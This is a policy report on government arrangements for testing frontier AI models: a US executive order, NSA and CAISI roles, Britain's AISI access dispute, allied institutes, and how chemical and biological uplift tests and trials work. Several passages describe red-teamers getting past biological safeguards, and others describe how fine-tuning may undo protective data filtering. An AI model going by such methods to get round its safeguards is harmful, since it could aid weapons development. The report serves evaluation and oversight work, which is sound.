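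Executive Order 14409 concerns cyber abilities. Its text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gives the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to create a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for working with developers. A model whose cyber abilities pass the benchmark's threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". For a company that takes part, the process would go roughly like this:

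1. The developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a covered frontier model.
2. The agencies assess the model with the classified benchmark, and the director of the NSA decides whether it qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, with protections for trade secrets and against leaks.
4. The government and the developer choose "trusted partners", who receive the model early so that they can use it to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

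Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer releases a covered model to "other trusted partners", though many accounts describe them as a period before public release. Because those partners may have the model for some time before the public does, the government could see it well over a month before ordinary users.

The order is ambiguous about who sets the threshold. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA are jointly responsible for the benchmark and for determining the threshold, but the next sentence assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director. That phrase could refer to the threshold, the decision about a particular model, or both. On any of these readings, the director decides which models are covered.

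Before making this decision, the director must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, other Pentagon officials. The director does not have to consult Commerce. The section on frontier models mentions Commerce once, where it requires the three lead agencies to consult the commerce secretary, through the director of NIST, while they design the benchmark and framework, though they can ignore his advice. The order does not mention CAISI or TRAINS.

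Homeland Security did better than Commerce. Under the 2024 plan it mainly supplied information on chemical and biological threats and applied the institute's guidance to critical infrastructure. CISA now helps to design the cyber tests. It must also help organisations with small security teams, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, to use AI for cyber defence, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The Treasury, which was not a founding member of TRAINS, became one of the three lead agencies and had to set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.

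### How voluntary are the tests?

Trump ruled out using this part of the order to create a compulsory licence or approval for new models. A company can refuse to hand over its model, or it can take part and still release the model against the government's advice.

A developer cannot refuse to have its model designated as covered. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, an American think tank, complained that the NSA makes the decision "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". The agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company might learn that its model is covered without learning why. The order sets no penalty for the designation, but customers, insurers or export-control officials might well treat a covered model differently.

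According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, a company could apparently release its model if the 30 days ran out before the agencies had finished, or while they still disagreed with the company about a fix, but it would have to fear legal and financial retaliation. The administration had already suddenly restricted access to Anthropic's models on national security grounds. The ban on licensing may therefore protect companies less than it appears to, because the government can use other powers against a release it dislikes.

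The agencies finalised the tests roughly on time. On 3 August a White House official said that the details were final, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had broken into other companies' systems. The official did not immediately explain what the government would measure or how it would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). That month the White House told developers that the programme would exclude open-weight models. This is a large gap, because a developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model or repair its safeguards once people have downloaded it.

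### Should the NSA set the standard and also apply it?

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, written by Mingyan Liu and published by the Federation of American Scientists in October 2026, objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. No technical expert outside the process can catch a mistake. If the benchmark overrated a certain kind of model, for instance, the NSA itself would have to notice that its test was wrong.

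Liu wants the Pentagon to appoint outside assessors from federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. These centres do long-term technical work for a government sponsor, and often have secure buildings and staff with security clearances. The assessors would examine the evidence, but government agencies would still make the final decision. The government already does something similar for cloud computing, where outside assessors check a service before agencies authorise it.

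Liu also proposes that NIST publish the qualifications for trusted partners after consulting the NSA and CISA. The order contains no criteria, so a power company that does not get early access to a model cannot tell whether it failed a test or lacked the right contacts. The proposal would give Commerce a definite job in the framework without exposing any secrets about hacking.

The outside assessors would be independent of AI companies, since their contracts restrict work for anyone but their sponsor, but much less independent of the Pentagon, which would appoint them and already pays the centres that Liu names. They might still catch technical errors, but could find it awkward to tell the Pentagon that one of its agencies had designed a bad test. Including CAISI, or a laboratory sponsored by the Energy Department, on the panel would reduce this problem.

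Neither the NSA nor the White House appears to have replied to Liu publicly. Officials could cite the order's consultation requirements as a partial answer, because the national cyber director and CISA can object before the NSA director designates a model. But both are part of the same government as the NSA, and the NSA director can overrule them.

### The June memorandum and "all the models"

A few days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum on the use of AI by the military and intelligence agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) lists 15 addressees, from the secretary of state to the national cyber director, but not the commerce secretary.

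Most of the memorandum concerns AI that the security agencies use. They are to get the most advanced models "without delay" and from several suppliers. The NSA director and the director of national intelligence had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security work. The Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies were to help plan an AI test range and form partnerships with companies, which could include joint red-teaming.

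Trump also used it to rescind Biden's National Security Memorandum 25, which removed the presidential instructions behind the 2024 division of labour, including the requirement that other agencies send their test results to the institute within 30 days. The public text does not replace that requirement, although a classified annex that was due by September may contain something relevant. CAISI still has Lutnick's mandate to coordinate with other departments, but a commerce secretary cannot order the NSA to share anything.

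The memorandum could make some companies warier of the Pentagon. Agencies must ensure that no supplier can switch off or restrict an AI system the military depends on, and must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this and the administration's other policies. They can make exceptions of up to a year, including for testing. A developer that had clashed with the Pentagon over military uses could therefore still let it test a model.

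In August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted access to "all the models". DiMolfetta notes that "access" could mean using a company's ordinary service, running a copy on government computers, or testing a model for security. Kosiba did not name any companies or confirm that the NSA had received an unreleased model. His remarks did not show that the voluntary testing programme was fully working.

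The NSA would use AI models as well as evaluate them. According to New York Times reporting that DiMolfetta cites, it was using Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. This should make it a better evaluator, but an agency that benefits from a model's hacking ability may be less eager to have the developer remove that ability. Under the 2024 plan, Commerce, which does not break into foreign networks, would have told the developer about dangerous results.

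### The Super Intelligence Force and the September accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six companies signed a voluntary safety accord. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, among other subjects (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Vice President JD Vance presented it as evidence that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times (2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*).

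Five days later Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Clayton's remit extends beyond intelligence to broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*. The task force also includes Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, whose department helps to lead the work under Order 14409, according to Carter (2026) in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. Trump said the task force would consult consumers, religious organisations and infrastructure operators as well as AI companies (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

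The NSA director decides which models are covered, and the director of national intelligence leads the policy. These powers give the intelligence agencies more control than other agencies, without the White House having to build an evaluation centre inside the intelligence community.

In December the Force agreed dates with the six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. By the end of 2026 each is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work.

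None of these dated commitments requires a company to give a model to CAISI or the NSA. The accord also covers a different group of companies from CAISI's agreements. Microsoft has an agreement with CAISI but is not one of the accord's six signatories. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but are not among the five developers whose agreements CAISI has announced.

### What is left for CAISI and TRAINS

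CAISI still has a substantial job in December 2026. Lutnick's mandate for it to lead unclassified evaluations stands, and Order 14409 does not address chemical or biological risks. The NSA has little reason to take over work such as the chemistry tests that Scale AI published with CAISI in October. CAISI can also keep testing models' hacking ability, so two parts of the government may now examine the same model for the same danger with different tests.

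The TRAINS taskforce would be the obvious place for the agencies to compare their results, since the NSA has belonged to it from the start, but it is unclear whether they use it for that. NIST's public description of the taskforce dates from 4 May 2026, a month before Trump signed the order and rescinded the memorandum on which TRAINS was based. CAISI still appears to chair the taskforce, but it has no right to the members' results and relies on them to share voluntarily.

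The order also does not explain whether giving CAISI a model under an existing agreement counts as giving it to the government for the NSA's 30 days. If it doesn't, a company may have to arrange access twice, and a small developer with few people to spare for government tests may choose to do so only once.

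## How do other countries arrange these partnerships, and what do allies share?

Australia set up its AI safety institute two years after Britain and the United States and, like them, placed it in a civilian ministry, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The institute relies on other agencies for security expertise. France instead put its institute under the joint direction of the economy ministry and the prime minister's defence and security staff. Germany had no institute in the international network when the network began in 2024, and its cyber agency studied the security of AI.

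### Australia

The main security partner of Australia's AI Safety Institute is the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), which intercepts foreign communications, carries out cyber operations and runs the national cyber security centre. It therefore does the work of both GCHQ and the NCSC. The institute's *About us* page lists ASD as a technical partner, along with the national science agency, CSIRO. The institute also works with the National Intelligence Community, which is made up of the country's intelligence agencies.

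The institute does not say there what ASD does for it. ASD's staff might write cyber tests, compare the results with real attacks, or only comment on drafts. The Defence Science and Technology Group, Australia's counterpart to Dstl, does not appear among the institute's named partners or in the safety chapter of Australia's National AI Plan. The group may still work with the institute. Britain announced Dstl's role in a single sentence, and Australia may have announced less.

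Australia's interior ministry, Home Affairs, has a bigger role than Britain's Home Office. The plan's safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources), names Home Affairs as the lead on national security policy for AI. The ministry has helped strengthen critical infrastructure and worked with other countries on AI security. It also oversees the security rules that federal departments follow before authorising an AI system for their own use.

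Home Affairs also coordinates a group of agencies that deals with synthetic biology and AI. Synthetic biology means designing or altering organisms, often with DNA that a company makes to order. The two subjects belong together because an AI model might help someone design a dangerous organism, and synthetic biology would supply the means to make it. The government's plan does not list the group's members, so it is unclear whether Australia's AI safety institute is one of them. If it is, it would be one of several participants in a group that the interior ministry runs, whereas Britain's AISI leads the testing of models for biological risks, with advice from Dstl.

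Security is also a smaller part of the Australian institute's job. The government asked it to study "upstream" risks, which come from what a model can do and how its developer built it, and "downstream" harms, which people suffer when someone uses the model. The downstream work involves regulators for privacy, consumer protection, online safety and workers' rights. The Australian institute helps regulators uphold legal standards of fairness, while Britain dropped bias and freedom of speech from AISI's remit in 2025.

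Under the plan, the institute also works with other countries on the science of AI safety, while the national security agencies work with their own foreign partners on emerging threats, including the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people can). Australia could therefore receive two accounts of the same dangerous model, one from AISI and one from an intelligence ally. The institute would benefit from comparing them, but it can do so only if ASD is allowed to share the ally's account.

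### France

France opened its institute, INESIA, in early 2025. According to the national measurement and testing laboratory (LNE, 2025), INESIA is led by the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN) and the economy ministry's Directorate General for Enterprise. The SGDSN coordinates security policy for the prime minister and oversees the protection of state secrets.

The government formed INESIA from four existing organisations without creating a new legal body. Its members are LNE, the cyber agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, and PEReN, a government data science unit that studies online platforms. ANSSI is part of the SGDSN, as is one of INESIA's two leaders. Unlike ANSSI, which is a member of INESIA, the NCSC advises AISI from outside.

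Unlike their British counterparts, French officials can also tell developers that lending a model to ANSSI does not mean lending it to an intelligence agency. ANSSI only defends networks, and other French services handle spying and offensive hacking. A company might still wonder what ANSSI passes on.

Much of INESIA's testing experience is civilian. LNE has specialised in measuring AI for more than 15 years and has carried out over 1,500 evaluations of language, image and robotics systems. Most of those were presumably of ordinary products, and testing whether a robot works reliably does little to prepare evaluators to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

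In France, the documented joint work is mostly about cyber security. For the Paris AI summit of February 2025, ANSSI (2025) prepared an analysis of cyber risks to AI systems with the data protection authority, the defence ministry's AI agency (AMIAD) and the three other members of INESIA. Nineteen countries signed the analysis. AMIAD contributed although it is not a member of INESIA, so France's defence experts can take part in a project without belonging to the institute. ANSSI also organised a crisis exercise for AI and cyber specialists.

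INESIA later held a science day, where it presented work on how AI affects the security of critical information systems, according to ANSSI's *Retour sur la journée scientifique de l'INESIA*. Its first publications, released on 7 December 2026, include an analysis of what advanced AI means for national security, and LeMagIT's *IA et sécurité* (2026) reports the finding that frontier models are speeding up automated attacks. Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) describes France as trying to gain influence through safety expertise because it is far behind the United States and China in building models.

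INESIA took almost two years to publish, whereas AISI released test results within its first year. One possible reason is the secretariat's caution. Another is that INESIA depends on four organisations with their own budgets and priorities, while AISI could hire people for the work.

### Other countries

Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore all started their institutes in 2024. None of them put a defence or security body in charge.

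| Country | Where the work sits | Link to security agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Industry department | ASD is a technical partner; Home Affairs leads national security policy on AI |
| Canada | Innovation ministry | The institute's agreement with Britain provides for sensitive reporting through intelligence channels |
| France | Network of four public bodies | The SGDSN is joint leader; ANSSI is a member |
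| Germany | No institute among the international network's founding members | The cyber agency, BSI, answers to the interior ministry and studies AI security itself |
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the economy ministry | The defence ministry, the police agency and the national security secretariat take part |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University | The Cyber Security Agency publishes its own guidance on securing AI systems |
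| South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, under the science ministry | The founding partners were mainly companies, universities and research bodies |

Japan's arrangement looks most like the American TRAINS Taskforce, because many ministries support one civilian institute. But Japan included economic, science and foreign policy officials from the start, and its institute's best-known early products were public guides to evaluating and red-teaming AI systems. Singapore's institute is the furthest from the security agencies because a university hosts it.

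### What each arrangement makes easier and harder

A civilian institute with outside partners can usually hire more widely than a security agency, because many of its jobs don't need a clearance. It can also publish more easily, and developers may be more willing to show it unfinished products. But it has to ask its partners for anything secret. The Australian institute cannot order ASD to spend time on a test, and if ASD has a crisis, the test will probably wait.

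A security body that directs the work can settle such questions itself. The SGDSN can decide which members of INESIA need to see a secret document, ask ANSSI for staff, and pass a warning to the prime minister without going through another ministry. But outsiders have more reason to worry about what such a body leaves out, especially if a finding embarrasses the government or reveals a weakness the state would like to exploit. France reduced this risk by giving half of the leadership to the economy ministry, although that ministry is not neutral either, because it wants French AI companies to succeed.

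Where a country has no institute, the existing agencies keep their own experts, and nobody has to move staff or build a new laboratory. In Germany, this lets the BSI work on AI as part of its normal work protecting networks. However, a cyber agency is less likely to notice biological risks, and a foreign developer may not know which office to approach about a model that raises several dangers. The European Commission's AI Office represents the EU in the international network, so Germany is represented there, but this does not give German agencies their own laboratory.

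None of these designs reliably leads to model access. On 10 September 2026 the EU's cyber agency, ENISA, began testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 after months of talks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. By then Anthropic had released a newer version, Mythos 5.1. Neither ENISA nor AISI had access to it, even though AISI has much more experience testing frontier models.

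### What allies share openly

The institutes share methods more freely than anything else. Their main forum is an international network founded in November 2024 by ten members: Britain, the United States, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. It was originally called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

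Its members run joint tests, in which several institutes examine AI systems and compare their methods. Australia has taken part in exercises on testing general-purpose models, on how AI performs in different languages, and on whether AI agents leak data, commit fraud or create cyber threats. The comparisons are useful because small choices can change a score a lot. One institute might give an agent ten attempts at a task and another only three, or they might use different tools. If their results disagree, they first have to find out whether the models differ or only the tests do. Tests in several languages also reveal safeguards that work in English but fail in, say, Korean.

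None of this requires an institute to reveal how a weapon works or which hospital's computers are easy to break into. That makes the network suitable for countries that don't share intelligence with one another, but it limits what members can learn there about the worst risks.

AISI has closer agreements with individual institutes. On 25 May 2026 Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, signed a memorandum in Canberra with Andrew Charlton, an Australian minister responsible for technology. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* describes an agreement to share research findings and information about what frontier models can do, including how attackers and defenders could use them in cyber security. The two institutes will also work on good practice in testing and may exchange staff.

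The published account of the memorandum mentions no provision for sharing classified findings or unreleased models. The Australian institute has its own memoranda with frontier AI companies, so it does not have to depend on AISI for access. AISI can still tell Australia what it has learned, as far as the developer's conditions and British secrecy rules allow.

### What goes through intelligence channels

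Britain and Canada went further on 13 October 2026, when they renewed a partnership between their institutes that dates from May 2024. Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) sets out three areas of work:

- The two countries will develop compatible security standards for AI and look for areas where they could agree on international ones.
- They will exchange more information, using "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting", and share lessons on making their societies more resilient.
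- Their institutes will hold regular exchanges on model capabilities, new risks and testing methods.

The two governments will also explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, but they have not yet committed to either.

AI safety institutes could use the channels of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance to share findings that are too sensitive to email. One example would be a report from AISI to the Canadian institute on how a model found an unknown flaw in a power company's software. British and Canadian intelligence agencies already have secure networks for such material, and officials with the right clearance. AISI could send the report over those networks, and a cleared member of the Canadian institute could read it.

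But fewer people can then use the finding. A Canadian researcher without a clearance would get a summary or nothing. Intelligence allies also usually let the country that supplied information decide who else may see it, so Canada would need Britain's permission to put a British secret into a report for the international network. Of the seven countries in the table, only Australia and Canada belong to the Five Eyes. France and Japan would need separate arrangements with Britain to receive the same material.

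The Five Eyes countries already work together on AI without the institutes. In June 2026 their cyber agencies jointly urged organisations to act on the fast-changing risks from AI. The British–Canadian agreement gives the institutes a way to take part in that older partnership.

Partners mainly use these arrangements to share knowledge about models. The models belong to their developers, most of which are American, and in September 2026 the White House showed how much its allies' testing depended on those developers.

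### The 17 days without new American models

In June the US government temporarily barred foreign users from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It cited national security and disagreed with Anthropic over a possible way around a model's safeguards, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence research institute RUSI. Anthropic suspended access for all customers because blocking only foreign ones was so difficult. The government lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 in July.

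Order 14409, issued in June, gives American agencies an early look at models with strong cyber abilities. In August nobody outside the administration knew whether an ally could count as a "trusted partner" under the order. Axios asked the White House, which declined to comment, and the British government, which did not reply (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to AISI. The Next Web, citing the Financial Times, reports that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from AISI before launch, and that comparable American organisations did have access. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* notes that the model had relaxed safeguards, which made it especially interesting to a security tester. Anthropic restricted it to approved members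 of Project Glasswing, an industry group it had formed around the original Mythos.

At that point it could have been a single company's decision. The Cabinet Office said that AISI was still working with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that month. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy in the White House. A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day. Trump had met Burnham in New York on 22 September. Kelly notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on the day of that meeting.

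A senior American official gave Politico two reasons for the request: the government wanted to secure American systems before developers shared the models with partners, and the developers were "American companies". The official added that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. AISI's early test of GPT-6 Astra fits that account only if American agencies had already finished with it. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, links the request to White House concern about cyber risks after a series of incidents.

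The first reason makes some sense. If a model can find unknown flaws, whoever has it first can fix them first. But a British testing institute is an unlikely attacker, and Britain needs time to repair its own systems too. Anthropic had also given Mythos 5.1 to a group of private American organisations. A leak from one of them would be as damaging as a leak from AISI, so the rule seems to have been as much about putting American interests first as about keeping the model safe.

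Some observers expected the change to last. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, called it "unserious" for a British AI strategy to rely on AISI beyond the next two years. He argued that the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and could see a British-led network of institutes as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, considered the change a loss for safety in general, because AISI has more capacity than its American counterpart. He thought the United States was also giving up test results that its own agencies might not have been able to produce.

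### How access came back

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. Butcher (2026) reports in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that AISI regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after Narayan had lobbied behind the scenes. Butcher writes that the White House had "ordered" the companies to stop sharing, while Politico described a request. The difference may not have mattered much to Anthropic, which had lost its foreign customers because of a government directive three months earlier.

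Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. AISI had already missed Mythos 5.1 before those 17 days began, so the actual gap in its testing was longer. AISI could have used the September models as an ordinary customer after their release, but not before, when a developer can still fix problems that testers find.

The administration gave no public reason for the reversal. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately reply to Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Narayan's lobbying is the only cause given in the reports. The reversal came two days after Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents, so the administration may have been growing more sympathetic to safety work in general. Or American agencies may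 have finished reviewing the September models and no longer minded who saw them. That would explain why access to those models returned, but not why the White House would drop its rule for later ones.

By late November AISI had test results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, so the cooperation had resumed in practice. But AISI's access was still voluntary, and the White House had not published a promise not to interfere with the arrangement. Cavanaugh and Camilleri therefore want AISI to do more work that doesn't depend on early access, such as research on verifying what AI developers are doing and tracing the actions of AI agents. They think other countries might trust AISI with this because neither of the two AI superpowers runs it.

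The interruption also affected Britain's partners. AISI can only tell Australia or Canada about models it has tested, so while the request was in force it had nothing to report on most new American models. Two days after the Telegraph's report, Britain and Canada announced their renewed partnership.

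## What do joint tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks involve?

Once an AI safety institute has a model, it needs to work with its security partners to judge whether the model could help someone make a weapon. Together they decide which threats matter, write questions, run the model and grade its answers. They compare the results with what people achieve without AI, then report the findings to ministers and the developer.

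### How a test proceeds

The partners start by describing an attacker: what the person wants, how much training they have and what equipment they could get. Intelligence agencies and interior ministries know which groups have shown an interest in chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Weapons scientists, from Dstl in Britain or the national laboratories in the United States, can then identify the steps at which that attacker would probably fail. These steps matter most because a model adds little danger by explaining an easy step well.

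The right measure of uplift depends on the attacker. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), a study from Los Alamos, suggests that for a lone amateur it might be whether they finish a procedure, and for a more capable attacker, how much they produce. Developers also see threats that agencies may miss. In September 2026 Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026). It is therefore worth testing how much models help trained people, although the laboratory trials described below all recruited beginners.

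Specialists with security clearance then write questions about the hardest steps. For practical tests, they choose a harmless procedure that needs similar skills. Romero-Severson and colleagues put safety first among the properties of a good procedure, and say that even a beginner's likely mistakes must not create a hazard. The procedure should also be so hard that few people manage it without AI, because otherwise the test could not show an improvement.

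The institute's engineers run the model, often with its safeguards reduced. They repeat each task, usually ten times at AISI, because the model's answers may vary. If the questions are secret, the engineers need a security partner's computers and the developer's consent to install the model there.

AISI uses other language models to grade many of the answers. Laboratory instructions are scored from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 means they lack an essential component. Human specialists have to set the grading rules because a fluent answer can contain an error that only someone with practical experience would notice. AISI also checked some of the AI-written instructions in a real laboratory, which tests the grading much better than asking another model to grade the same answers.

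To interpret the score, the testers need to know how people do without AI, so they give the same task to experts or to a group of beginners with only the internet. Ministers then need to know how much more likely an attack has become, and a defence laboratory or intelligence agency can judge this better than AI researchers can. The developer needs to know what kind of request got through, in enough detail to fix the problem but without secrets that its staff are not allowed to see.

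### Question sets

A question set is the cheapest test to run and the easiest to repeat. AISI has two private sets, one on chemistry and one on biology, each with more than 280 open-ended questions. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, experts with doctorates or similar experience scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. Models first overtook the biology experts in early 2024, and the best models later scored 60% higher than the experts, or about 61%. On biology questions about what to do when an experiment goes wrong, experts scored 44% and the best models scored almost 90% higher, or roughly 83%.

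These scores show how fast models are improving and which of them know most, but not whether anyone could act on the answers.

Some tests use longer tasks, which are closer to real work. AISI asks models to write protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment, and first saw workable ones in late 2024. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on tasks that need both biology and software skills, and leading models already match or exceed human experts on it. In a laboratory check, a robot successfully joined pieces of DNA using a protocol that an OpenAI model wrote and ran. This matters because the robot takes over some of the manual work at which beginners fail.

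### Expert probing

Expert probing, or red-teaming, can uncover dangers that nobody thought to include in a question set, because the specialist follows up promising leads. It depends heavily on security partners, because the specialist has to recognise a dangerous answer immediately.

The American national laboratories take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory sent Jessica Baweja, an applied research psychologist, and Nathan Hodas, who leads its investment in generative AI (PNNL, 2024). Neither job is in weapons science, so the laboratories seem to contribute knowledge of AI and its users as well as of weapons. CAISI has also tested individual models for biological risks, including Claude Opus 4.5, and Anthropic's safety report for that model has a section on the testing.

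Probing by a specialist cannot show how often a model would help an ordinary person, because the specialist already knows what a good answer looks like. The result also depends on who does the probing and for how long. When AISI tried to get past the safeguards on biological questions in two models released six months apart, an expert needed ten minutes for one and more than seven hours for the other, so a team that stopped after an afternoon would have reported the second model as secure.

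### Uplift studies and the problem of numbers

In a controlled uplift study, researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups. Both groups get the same task and internet access, but only one gets an AI model. Without random assignment, more skilled or motivated people might end up in the AI group and make the model look more useful than it is. Such a study takes months, and chance can easily hide an effect or make one appear where there is none.

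In an invented example with 20 people in each group, four finish the task without AI and eight finish with it, so the success rate doubles from 20% to 40%. If AI made no difference and everyone had a 30% chance of finishing, a gap of four or more people in either direction would still appear in over a fifth of such trials.

Statisticians usually express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95 out of 100 repeated trials. For two groups of *n* people with success rates *p* (without AI) and *q* (with AI), the interval for the gap is roughly:

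(*q* − *p*) ± 1.96 × √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *q*(1 − *q*)/*n*]

With the same invented success rates and larger groups, the range narrows:

| People in each group | Success without AI | Success with AI | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 40% | −8 to +48 percentage points |
| 80 | 20% | 40% | +6 to +34 percentage points |
| 200 | 20% | 40% | +11 to +29 percentage points |

With 20 people in each group, the model might have slightly hindered people or more than tripled their chances of success, a range too wide to be of much use to a minister. Making each group four times larger only halves the width of that range, which is why good trials are expensive.

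### What the trials found

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that together resembled making a virus, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. About half could use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

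The trial could easily have missed some uplift, even though the result looks like none. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Other results suggested a smaller benefit. The AI group had a higher success rate at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. A statistical model combining all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is quite possible, but the AI models probably didn't make beginners several times as successful. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show how to handle equipment, while chatbots mostly describe it.

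Los Alamos ran a much smaller pilot in which ten of its employees, none of whom had worked in a biology laboratory, tried to get harmless bacteria to produce a protein. On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 finished, compared with one of the five with only the internet. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. When the laboratory checked the samples with an instrument, it found the right protein for only three people in the ChatGPT group and two in the internet group, a difference of one person. Staff had helped participants who got stuck, which probably hid some of the difference between the groups.

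Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift studies should concentrate on how AI changes what people do, more than on statistical significance. By watching volunteers, they found that an earlier version of the AI system kept telling people to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. A developer could use findings like this to decide which kinds of instruction to restrict. But a government deciding how worried to be still needs an estimate of the size of the effect, which a study of ten people can't provide.

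The effects are much larger in studies of work at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners without it, with a range from 2.63 to 6.87. They also beat experts with internet access on three of the four task sets that allowed the comparison. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary, points out that accuracy was still low, at about 17% with AI and 5% without. Zhang also found that models working alone often did better than the beginners using them, so a more skilled user might get considerably more help.

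AISI found something similar when it asked people without a scientific background to write a protocol for an experiment with viruses. The odds of writing a workable protocol were 4.7 times as high with AI as with only the internet, with a range from 2.8 to 7.9. The share of people who succeeded rose by a smaller factor. For example, if 20% had succeeded without AI (an invented figure), their odds would be one to four, and multiplying those odds by 4.7 gives a success rate of about 54%.

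Together the studies suggest that in 2025 AI helped beginners far more with planning and writing than with manual work. Their findings differ on whether using the model more leads to better laboratory results. AISI says it did in its internal studies, but Hong and colleagues found no such link in the cell-growing task they examined. This may be because the tasks differed, or because the most determined people in AISI's studies both asked more questions and tried harder.

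The models in the laboratory trials are now well out of date. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It placed the model just below its threshold for helping to create new kinds of weapon, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. The company has also said that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant biological uplift. A trial that found little effect in 2025 is therefore weak reassurance at the end of 2026.

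AISI has begun to test the controls on specialised biological models. In a study of open-weight protein models published in October 2026, it found that removing dangerous material from the training data was effective, but that further training might undo the protection. In a second study, it tested whether AI agents could rebuild a biological tool from a published description. If they can, restricting access to the original is less effective.

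### The nuclear classifier

Specialists who test AI models for nuclear risks cannot share most of what they know with the developer. The most detailed public example of a way around this is a project between Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons.

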